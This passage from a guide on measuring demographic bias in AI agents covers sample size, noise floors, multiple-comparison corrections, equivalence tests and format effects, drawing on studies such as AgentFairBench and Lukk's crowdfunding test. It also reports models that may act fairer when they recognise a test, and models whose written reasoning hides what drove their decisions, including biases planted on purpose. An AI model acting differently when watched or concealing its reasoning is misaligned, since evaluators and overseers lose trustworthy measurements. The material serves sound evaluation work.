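Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The part in square brackets reflects how much individual results vary. They vary most when success rates are near 50%.

| Success rates | Tasks per group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 98% and 96% | 1,140 |
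| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 |

Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 25 times as many tasks as detecting a 10-point gap, because the formula for the number of tasks divides by the square of the gap. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models' test results, includes this kind of calculation.

With 100 tasks per group, the retailer would detect a true difference between 50% and 40% only about 30% of the time. The measured gap would have to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant, so a test this small would exaggerate any real 10-point gap it detected.

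### Why repeated results count for less

The formula assumes that the results are independent of each other. But in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, each person did four tasks. Someone whose messages confuse the agent may have trouble with all four, so a fourth task from the same person adds less information than a first task from someone new. Repeated runs of one task also add less information than runs of new tasks, because the task is equally hard each time.

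A standard adjustment is

effective number of results = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of results per person (or runs per task). The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people (or tasks). If ρ is 0, every result counts in full. If it is 1, each person counts only once, however many tasks they do.

With four tasks per person and a ρ of 0.2, the tester has to divide the number of results by 1.6, so 385 results give only as much information as 241 independent ones. Matching 385 independent results would take 616 results per group, from 154 people. If ρ was 0.2 in Seshadri and colleagues' study, the 95% confidence interval for their 11-point dialect gap would run from roughly 3 to 19 points, instead of 5 to 18.

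Accounting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from its true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage, which made the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

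Miller also calculated how much repeated runs help when tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes ρ one third. Running 100 tasks ten times each takes 1,000 runs but is only as informative as running 250 different tasks once each. Even with unlimited repeats, the 100 tasks would be no more informative than 300 different tasks run once each. Evaluators who can do more runs should therefore usually add new tasks before repeating existing ones.

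When both groups attempt the same tasks, as in a matched set, differences in task difficulty cancel out and the test needs far fewer runs. Suppose the agent succeeds only with the standard English wording in 15% of tasks, only with the second-language wording in 5%, and gets the same result with both in the rest. The gap is again 10 points, but detecting it takes only about 150 tasks, or 300 runs in total instead of 770.

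### Replicates and the noise floor

A replicate is the same input submitted again. Replicates show how much a system's results vary when nothing about the user has changed. The noise floor is the difference between groups expected from this variation alone.

Agents' scores can vary widely between repeated runs of the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software bugs, for 60,000 runs in all. The gap between the best and worst of the ten success rates was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences led to quite different attempts at a fix.

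Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation between runs. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still change the output. One agent at temperature zero fixed between 19.8% and 25.2% of the bugs, depending on the run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other causes outside the model, such as timeouts, retry rules and tool errors.

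Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the tester would then be measuring a different system from the one customers use. Lowering it can also make repeated runs useless. At temperature zero, a model might always correctly answer a question it gets right 60% of the time at its normal temperature, and always miss one it gets right 40% of the time. Repeating either question at zero would not show how close the model was to giving the other answer.

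*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of the configurations it tested completed their task in some runs but not in others. A fairness test should count an unfinished run as a failure. If the tester drops unfinished runs instead, and one group has more of them, that group's success rate will look better than it is.

### What AgentFairBench measures

Morla and colleagues built replicates into AgentFairBench and found a mistake that is easy to make in tests with more than two groups. They wrote 48 fictional profiles with no demographic details, 24 for hiring and 12 each for lending and medical triage. They paired each profile with six names, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (white, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). For each pairing, the model made a yes-or-no decision and gave a score, from 0 to 100 in hiring and from 1 to 5 in lending and triage.

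The study covered three Anthropic models, Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and a small model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B. The data contain 7,909 decisions from June and August 2026, with two or three replicates of most inputs. The prompt had five versions. One told the model to decide directly, another to reason step by step, and another to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. A fourth let the model ask for more information, and the fifth was a control for prompt length.

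Each decision in AgentFairBench comes from a single model call, and no tools run. A model that requests more information gets none and still has to decide. The benchmark therefore tests decisions that an agent might make, but not how differences build up over several steps. Its noise figures may also be too low for an agent that has to look things up before deciding.

### Why six groups look further apart than two runs

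Morla and colleagues first compared the spread in a profile's scores across its six names (the highest score minus the lowest) with the difference between two runs of the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted in an early draft as substantial disparity. Nearly all of the excess arose because the range of six scores tends to be wider than the range of two, even when names have no effect.

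For example, when two fair dice are rolled, the numbers differ by 1.9 on average. When six are rolled, the highest and lowest numbers differ by 4.1 on average, even though the dice are identical, because more rolls give more chances of an unusually high or low number.

To calculate the effect for scores, pick any point x on the scale. It lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all of them are below x or all are above it. If F(x) is the probability that one score is below x, the probability that all k are below it is F(x)ᵏ, and the probability that all are above it is (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding up what remains over every point on the scale gives the average spread:

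average spread of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, which is 2.25 times as large. The gap across six names will therefore average more than twice the gap between two runs, even if names have no effect on the model's scores.

Decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model randomly outputs "yes" for a profile 10% of the time. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

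| Number of groups | Inflation for scores | Inflation for decisions with 10% yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

The remedy is to compare the gap among the six names' scores with the gap that noise alone would produce among six scores. Morla and colleagues estimated the noise gap from the replicates, allowing for some profiles getting more variable scores than others. When Haiku decided directly on the hiring profiles, its scores for the six names were 11.6 points apart on average on a 100-point scale, and noise alone would have put them about 11.8 points apart.

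The correction reduced the number of comparisons above the noise floor from 32 of 40 to 10. Most of those ten come from Llama, which the researchers ran at temperature zero. It returned the same score for about 97% of repeated inputs, so its noise floor was often close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives huge, unreliable ratios.

Llama's scores are also hard to interpret because they contain almost no noise. If a model always gives the same text the same score, any difference between the scores for two names will exceed its noise floor, even if the names belong to the same group. Swapping names within a group is again a useful check.

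### The randomization test

A second method asks whether the same group tends to come out lower. If names make no difference, any of a profile's six scores could just as easily have gone to any of the six names. The tester can therefore imitate a world without group effects by shuffling the names:

1. Calculate the average score for each name group across all profiles, and subtract the lowest average from the highest.
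2. Within each profile, randomly reassign the six scores to the six names, then calculate the same difference again.
3. Repeat the second step 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

When only 1% of the name shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, a gap that size would be unlikely if the names made no difference. The names have to be shuffled within each profile because candidates differ in quality, and mixing their scores would hide a small group effect. The test works even if scores don't follow a bell curve.

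A permutation test can't use the spread within each profile, because reassigning a profile's six scores doesn't change the highest or lowest score, so every shuffle would give the same spread as the real data.

This is also why the two methods can disagree. Suppose every profile gets six scores, ranging from 70 to 80. The spread is 10 points whichever group gets the 70. If a different group gets it each time, no group is worse off on average, but if white men get it every time, the randomization test will almost certainly detect the pattern.

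Morla and colleagues found examples of both kinds of disagreement. In two of the 34 comparisons in their main analysis, the spread was clearly above the noise floor, but the randomization test found no consistent order. Both involved Llama, and the researchers advise caution because the noise floors were unstable. In four other comparisons, the spread was below the noise floor, but the test found a consistent order. This can happen because each group's average in hiring comes from 48 scores, which reduces the noise by a factor of about seven.

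### The four hiring results

All four results are from hiring, two from Sonnet and one each from Fable and Llama. The highest and lowest group averages were 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on the 100-point scale, and names typical of white men had the lowest average each time. In one of them, where Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50% of candidates with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of about 0.77, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

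The direction of the gap agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that most newer models slightly favour applicants with Black-coded names, but the evidence here is weaker. The randomization test shows that the six labels are not interchangeable, but not which group differs from the rest, and the researchers singled out white men after seeing the averages. Two further comparisons, both with Haiku, narrowly missed significance. White men were lowest in one, and Black men were lowest in the other, which had a larger gap of 4.5 points.

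A partial replication provides some support. Morla and colleagues wrote 12 of the hiring profiles first and added 12 later. When they combined results across prompts and models, white men's names came last in both halves. If all six groups were equally likely to come last, this would happen by chance one time in 36. But both halves used the same five names per group, so the models could be reacting to something about those names, such as how familiar they are. The next section discusses a larger follow-up on the same profiles.

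No comparison in lending or triage was significant. What that is worth depends on the size of effect the test could detect. Morla and colleagues express an effect as a shift in one group's scores, measured in standard deviations of the model's own noise:

| Profiles | Replicates | Power for a shift of 0.8 | Power for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |
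| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 36 | 3 | not stated | 97% |

If repeated scores for the same input have a standard deviation of 4 points, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations is 2 points. Haiku's lending and triage tests, with 12 profiles and three replicates, would probably have detected a shift of 0.8 standard deviations but would have missed a shift of 0.5 about half the time.

Morla and colleagues recommend 36 matched sets with three replicates. For six names, this takes 648 model calls per prompt, or about $1.30 at their price of $2.20 for 1,080 calls to Haiku. Fifty sets with two replicates would be about as powerful and take slightly fewer calls, but they prefer three replicates because the third gives a better estimate of the noise floor. Testing full conversations would cost far more, so this size is practical mainly for single decisions.

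### Testing many groups at once

The more comparisons a tester makes, the likelier it is that one of them is a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real gaps, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A fairness test can easily involve 20 or more comparisons. Six groups form 15 pairs, and testing each pair on both interview decisions and scores makes 30 comparisons. A tester who runs all 30 and publishes only the significant results will regularly report gaps that do not exist.

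The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it raises the limit a little after each result that passes. Both keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it reports. With 34 tests, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/34, the second with 5% × 2/34, and so on. The tester then finds the last p-value below its limit and counts that result and all earlier ones as significant.

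Working backwards from Morla and colleagues' corrected figures gives these values for their smallest results:

| Hiring comparison | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, decides directly | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Llama, decides directly | 0.0003 | 0.0029 | 0.0015 |
| Fable, simulated debate | 0.0010 | 0.0044 | 0.0016 |
| Sonnet, simulated debate | 0.0049 | 0.0059 | 0.0016 |
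| Haiku, may request information | 0.012 | 0.0074 | not reached |

Four results remain significant with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and three with Holm. The number also depends on which comparisons are included. Morla and colleagues had planned to include every comparison, even those that used overlapping data, and six results would have passed under that plan. They changed the rule after noticing the overlap and reported both numbers. The three results that pass both corrections are fairly secure, but the fourth depends on which correction is used.

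Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more data. To detect 50% against 40% success while making 20 comparisons with Bonferroni, the retailer needs about 730 tasks per group instead of 385. If it keeps 385, it will miss more real gaps, which harms the customers who get worse service. A reasonable compromise is to run a first test without correction, treat its significant results as tentative, and retest only those on new tasks. Choosing one main comparison in advance also helps, since that comparison needs no correction.

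*evalci* applies the Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction to every comparison it makes between models, so users cannot correct for only the few they want to report. A fairness test likewise needs to correct for every comparison it makes between groups.

### No gap found and no large gap

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two groups get equal service. For example, Seshadri and colleagues found no significant differences between India, Kenya and Nigeria, but their comparison had 80% power to detect only gaps of about 16 points or more, even if all the conversations were independent.

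Very large samples have the opposite problem. With a million customers in each group, a gap of 0.2 points would be statistically significant, though few people would consider it important.

Equivalence testing deals with both problems. The tester decides beforehand on the largest acceptable gap, called the margin, and then checks whether the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes three verdicts for a fairness audit. A system passes if the whole interval is inside the margin and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", and the company has to collect more data. The paper uses a 90% interval, which keeps the risk of wrongly passing an unfair system at 5%.

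With a margin of 5 points either way, the returns agent could get any of the three verdicts:

| Customers per group | Success rates | Gap and 90% interval | Significant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% and 80% | 1 (−8 to 10) | No | Insufficient information |
| 5,000 | 82% and 80% | 2 (0.7 to 3.3) | Yes | Pass |
| 500 | 90% and 80% | 10 (6.3 to 13.7) | Yes | Fail |

An ordinary significance test would clear the first agent and flag the second, although only the second has good evidence that its gap is small. Under the three-verdict rule, a company can't pass by running a test too small to detect a gap. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time for both groups, the test needs about 1,100 customers per group to give it an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 6,900 with a margin of 2.

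Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, applied this reasoning to a product that uses language models. Their company, Anterior, makes software that reads medical records and recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or send the case to a human reviewer. They compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 real cases, using a margin of 5 points and the stricter 95% interval:

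| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and over 50 | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

The intervals for sex, age and income are well inside the margin. The interval for race barely fits, and it extends past 5 points once the researchers account for differences in the insurers' guidelines. They rightly call the result for race inconclusive, since most records did not state the patient's race.

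The 5-point margin is generous, though, and Anterior chose it for its own product. The error rate is about 6%, so a group could have an error rate of 11%, nearly twice as high, and still be within the margin. A second limit, on the ratio of error rates, would prevent this.

### Small intersectional groups

Small groups have uncertain results, and they make the differences among all the groups look larger. If the agent succeeds in all 20 tasks for Black women over 55, its true failure rate for them could be as high as 14%. If a tester divides 5,000 customers into 100 groups of 50, all with a true success rate of 80%, the best and worst groups will typically be about 28 points apart by chance.

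Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that every common summary of the differences among groups has this flaw, including the largest gap and the average distance from the mean. They suggest estimating how much the true rates vary by subtracting the part due to noise:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

With the 100 groups above, the observed variance would be about 0.0032, which is also the squared standard error of each group's rate (0.8 × 0.2 / 50). Subtracting the squared standard error from the observed variance leaves roughly zero, which is correct because the groups' true rates are the same.

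Lum and colleagues tried a version of this correction on a model that predicts people's incomes from US census data. The model's true positive rates seemed to vary between racial groups and between age groups before the correction, but after it the data were compatible with no variation. They also warn that a small measured disparity does not guarantee that a system is fair.

The correction describes the groups as a whole. To estimate the rate for one small group, a tester can combine its own result with the average of all groups:

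pooled estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = true variance between groups / (true variance between groups + squared standard error of the group's rate)

Suppose the average success rate is 80%, and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points. The agent succeeds in 12 of 20 tasks for one group, or 60%. The squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2 / 20, or 0.008, so the weight w on the group's own rate is 0.0025/0.0105, or 0.24, and the pooled estimate is 75%. With 500 tasks at the same success rate, w would be 0.89 and the estimate 62%. The estimate for the small group moves most of the way to the average because a rate measured on only 20 tasks is imprecise.

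*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) proposes a related method that smooths a small group's results with information from reference groups. It points out that small samples distort most of the usual fairness metrics, including the impact ratio and equalized odds.

Pooling gives better estimates on average, but it can hide the kind of group a fairness test is meant to find. If the agent really fails 40% of the time for Black women over 55, and only for them, the pooled estimate of their failure rate will look nearly normal until the tester has collected many more cases. The tester should therefore publish each group's unpooled failure rate and number of tasks next to the pooled estimate, and treat a bad result in a small group as a reason to collect more data.

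Merging groups or leaving out small ones has a similar effect. Selvaraj and colleagues combined all non-white patients into one group because there were so few records for these patients. They acknowledge that this could hide differences within the group. Lum and colleagues object to dropping small groups because it excludes people who may already be marginalised.

A tester who invents the customers can avoid small groups by creating as many cases for Black women over 55 as for anyone else. A tester who recruits participants can seek out more people from small groups, though Seshadri and colleagues had difficulty recruiting older speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a shop's own records, the size of each group depends on who the customers are, so the retailer may need months of conversations to learn anything useful about the smallest groups.

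## When the test creates or hides the difference

The same model can seem to favour women in one test and men in another. In 2024, Nghiem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to choose among several job candidates, and the models preferred those with women's names. When the same models suggested a salary for one candidate at a time, they offered women less. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) lists several such contradictions and argues that the question format can cause them. A tester who finds a gap, or finds none, therefore has to ask whether another version of the test would give the same result.

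### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk wrote 75 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Adding names from four racial groups and two genders produced 600 versions. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people.

Compared with white claimants, the other groups did better in ratings, but two of them did worse in rankings:

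| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.04 (not quite significant) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.07 |

These differences are small. A gap of 0.07 positions is equivalent to an Asian claimant losing one place in every 15 rankings.

Lukk presented the rankings and the money task in two ways. In the obvious version, each set repeated the same request under different names. In the disguised version, each name came with a different request, and Lukk balanced the sets so that every group appeared with every request equally often. The typical model split the money equally in all of the obvious sets that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

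Lukk suggests three explanations for the equal splitting. The models may recognise a fairness test and behave well, or they may respond to the test's resemblance to bias tests in their training data. Or they may split the money equally because that is the right answer when only the names differ. Lukk objects to the last explanation because a model acting on this principle should also treat groups equally in the disguised version.

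Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may be noise, though. The figures ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random variation increases them. This variation is large when a model weighs different requests and absent when it splits the money equally. Disguised sets with names from a single group would have shown how large a gap noise alone produces, but Lukk's design has none.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

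In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) added that comparison and tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in other decisions. They took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage from AgentFairBench and added the names Lukk had used. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 40,726 requests. The models rated one application from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applications. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran explicitly allowed ties.

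The ranking sets came in four kinds:

| | Names from four racial groups | Names from one group |
|---|---|---|
| The same application four times | Obvious fairness test | Versions differ only in a hobby or neighbourhood |
| Four different applications | Disguised fairness test | Placebo |

A placebo comparison contains no real difference between groups, so any gap must come from noise or the test's design. Comparing sets with different hobbies shows whether models treat a trivial detail the same way they treat race.

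The researchers' main test, which they fixed before collecting data, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings, relative to white applicants. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The researchers also planned 36 comparisons across four groups, three domains and three formats, and none was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, with 56% of applicants shortlisted.

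Names may still have had a small effect on ratings. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). Each result would be significant on its own, and both gaps are in the same direction as Lukk's and about half as large. They also fit the slight preference for Black-coded names that Gao and colleagues found in most newer models. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models reason before rating job applicants, the gap for those models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

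### Which gaps the study could exclude

The study could exclude gaps as large as Lukk's in some comparisons but not in others:

| Format and domain | Lukk's largest gap | Gap detectable with 80% power | Did the study exclude a gap of Lukk's size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.090 points | 0.064 | Yes |
| Rating, lending | 0.090 points | 0.042 | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.090 points | 0.026 | Yes |
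| Ranking, hiring | 0.067 positions | 0.074 | Yes, for Black applicants |
| Ranking, lending | 0.067 positions | 0.132 | No |
| Ranking, triage | 0.067 positions | 0.232 | No |

The first result for hiring rankings was too imprecise to usefully limit the size of the gap, so the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked positions. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first result. In the combined data, the gap was only 0.008 positions, and the equivalence test put any true gap below 0.052.

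This is weaker evidence against Lukk than it appears, because the equivalence test compared Black and white applicants, while Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions was for Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them:

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
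|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted gaps, but the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero, and Lukk's ranking gaps are about that small. Planting a gap in the rankings also tests only the statistics, not whether the models detected which group a name suggests.

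A tester can check more of the process by planting a bias in the model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain applicants and to keep this out of its written reasoning. Their automated search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly identified the direction of all 34.

### Who has the better case

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that the reversal does not extend to the three domains they tested and may depend on something in Lukk's aid requests. When they gave those requests to their five models, they found, as Lukk had, a rating advantage for Black claimants and a ranking penalty for Asian claimants. Neither result was distinguishable from zero, so they are weak evidence for either side.

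Lukk's study covers more models and far more varied requests. The ban on ties may also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that a model forced to rank identical applications has to answer arbitrarily, and they accept that this could explain part of the reversal. But when they reanalysed Lukk's data, the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in the disguised sets (0.075 positions) than in the obvious ones (0.050). The requests in the disguised sets differ, so arbitrary choices between identical requests cannot explain the penalty there. Some real decisions also rule out ties, such as when an employer has only one vacancy.

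Other studies also suggest that format matters, though not always in the same direction. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, describes a test in which models favoured women when choosing between a man and a woman, but gave them close to equal ratings when scoring one résumé at a time. A test that used only ratings could therefore miss a preference that appears when models choose between candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), which also used choices between two candidates, reports an advantage for women more than four times as large in models trained to follow instructions as in the same kind of model before that training.

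A ranking test is therefore a poor substitute for a rating test if the retailer's screening agent rates applicants individually. If managers later ask the agent to rank a shortlist, the rating test won't cover that task.

### Order, layout and uneven samples

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the application listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these effects is uncertain, so the safest reading is that being listed first mattered about as much as any group signal.

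A tester who always listed the white applicant first would mistake the advantage of being first for racial bias. Rotating the order prevents that error, but it can hide a real problem. If the retailer lists applicants alphabetically for its agent, groups whose surnames tend to start with early letters may benefit. The tester should rotate the order to measure how the model responds to names, then test with the retailer's actual order to measure what happens to applicants.

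The order of answer options matters much more for some systems. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models built to return a choice with probabilities instead of text, and ordinary models for comparison. Across 1.638 million decisions, swapping two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

They also showed models pairs of sentences and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. One model gave the stereotypical sentence a probability of 1.00 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. The model was answering yes each time, so its average was almost exactly 0.5, which looks neutral.

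An option to abstain can hide a preference too. On BBQ questions that give too little information to answer, the commercial model Jev chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, but the small probabilities it gave to the other answers still leaned towards stereotypes. That lean may never affect a decision while "unknown" is available, but it could if an employer's form allows only yes or no.

The layout of the answers can change a bias score. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions in 22 layouts. For example, they marked answers with letters, numbers or bullets, and asked for the explanation before or after the answer. For a typical model and category, layout accounted for 55% to 61% of the variation in BBQ scores. On disambiguated questions about sexual orientation, GLM 4.7 Flash scored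 −0.145 in one layout and 0.005 in another.

The percentages compare the effect of layout only with random variation between repeated runs on the same questions. They show that layout matters more than this variation, but not that it matters more than real differences between models. Still, if two companies use different layouts, their published BBQ scores are not comparable.

Uneven samples can create a gap even when the wording and order are fair. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested a reworded rating instruction on a subset of job applications, those with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with white names 3.43. The gap was nearly the same with the original instruction (2.96 and 3.39), because the rule for assigning names had put more Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers gave each application an equal number of names from every group, the averages were 3.23 for Black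 names and 3.17 for white names.

### When a model recognises a fairness test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a request is a test. To measure it, Vohra and Ravikiran started a new session with each model, showed it a request it had received earlier, and asked what the request was for. Some questions were open-ended, and others offered five possible answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias".

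| Earlier request | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, four racial groups | 89% | 100% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, four racial groups | 2% | 70% |
| Different applications, one group (placebo) | 5% | 74% |
| One application | 0% | 10% to 96%, depending on the model |

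The multiple-choice figures are too high, since models called 74% of the placebo sets fairness tests although these sets compared no groups. Models probably chose that answer more often because they saw it in a list. The figures from the open answers may be too low because the researchers counted keywords, which miss unusual phrasing. Neither question shows what the model had recognised when it first made the decision.

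Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model concealed a preference. The models gave tied ranks within every set of otherwise identical applications, including sets that differed only in a hobby. This weakens Lukk's argument that equal splitting is specific to race and gender. But the models also called the hobby sets fairness tests, so the experiment can't show whether they tied the applications because they thought they were being tested or because the applications were equally good.

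The ties don't show how the agent would rank applicants who differ, which is another reason to submit the versions in a matched set separately. When the real task is ranking, it is better to use disguised sets in which every group appears equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

Experiments that make a test more obvious provide more direct evidence. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models which pronoun best fitted a person with a given trait, such as long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test, the models used "they" more and "he" less. The changed question itself could explain some of this shift, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" makes gender more prominent.

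*Value Leakage* (2026) made a cleaner change, adding a sentence that told models the prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the models' bias towards their own values. The study did not concern demographic groups, but the retailer could add the same sentence to half of its matched sets. A smaller gap in that half would suggest that tests understate the agent's bias when it recognises them.

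Audits of human employers have a similar weakness. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites evidence that employers discriminate less when they detect an audit, so the study audited most firms only once.

### Adding realistic detail

A test can also miss a gap because it is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with prompts that told models not to discriminate. In a basic résumé test, these instructions kept the racial gap below about 2 percentage points. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture.

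The gaps returned even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given details about Meta. Some combinations of model, details and anti-bias instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing statements about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

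Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the group signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks also changed the open models' internal calculations. They found the pattern of activity that distinguished one race or gender from the other and moved it to a neutral midpoint. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race and gender, not just to accidental features of the prompts.

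The size of the gaps is harder to interpret, because extra detail can change how many applicants a model accepts. If a model rejects nearly everyone, the gap between groups can only be small. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to be selective, so the researchers used an older Claude model for that test. A tester should report each group's selection rate for each prompt as well as the gap.

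Arcuschin and colleagues came closest to repeating the study. They used the same résumés with seven models, mostly from 2025, and again found that any hidden racial or gender preference favoured Black or female applicants. The gaps were smaller, at 3 to 5 points, which they attribute to letting the models reason before deciding. They may also have missed some effects because their statistical criteria were strict.

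Gao and colleagues found no significant racial or gender gap in a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, when they tested it with real job advertisements that included the employer's name and location. But neither study compared prompts with and without company details, so it is still unclear whether such details would bring gaps back in models from 2026.

### Watching models in conversation

Tang and colleagues propose replacing bias scores with observations of how models behave in conversation. In their method, two copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The researchers give one copy an identity, such as an older teacher, and leave the other without one. They then measure how often a copy gives way:

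shift rate = times it adopts the other's answer / times the two disagreed

Suppose a model concedes in 30% of disagreements with an anonymous partner, 36% when the partner is identified as Black, and 31% when the partner is identified as white. Revealing a Black identity adds 6 points and revealing a white one adds 1, so the difference in treatment is 5 points. Subtracting the anonymous rate removes the model's general tendency to concede.

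One study ran 8 million conversations with eight open-weight models, using questions from three fairness benchmarks, and looked for results that were significant with all three. GLM 4.7 Flash yielded more readily to a partner identified as Black than to one identified as white, and more readily to women than to men. Some models also yielded less readily when told to be a Black, older or female person than when told to be white, young or male.

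Most combinations of model and identity showed no effect that held across all three benchmarks. The exceptions deserve attention, because a false positive is unlikely to appear in the same direction on all three. But a model's behaviour when playing an older teacher shows how it imagines such a person, and we can't infer from that how it would treat one.

The reaction to a partner's identity is more relevant to the retailer, whose returns agent has to decide when a customer's objection is a good reason to change its answer. However, both partners here were language models, with the same weaknesses as other simulated users. Tang and colleagues also used only one conversation layout. Subtraction removes any effect the layout has on both groups equally, but another layout might change the difference between them.

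### Implicit stereotypes

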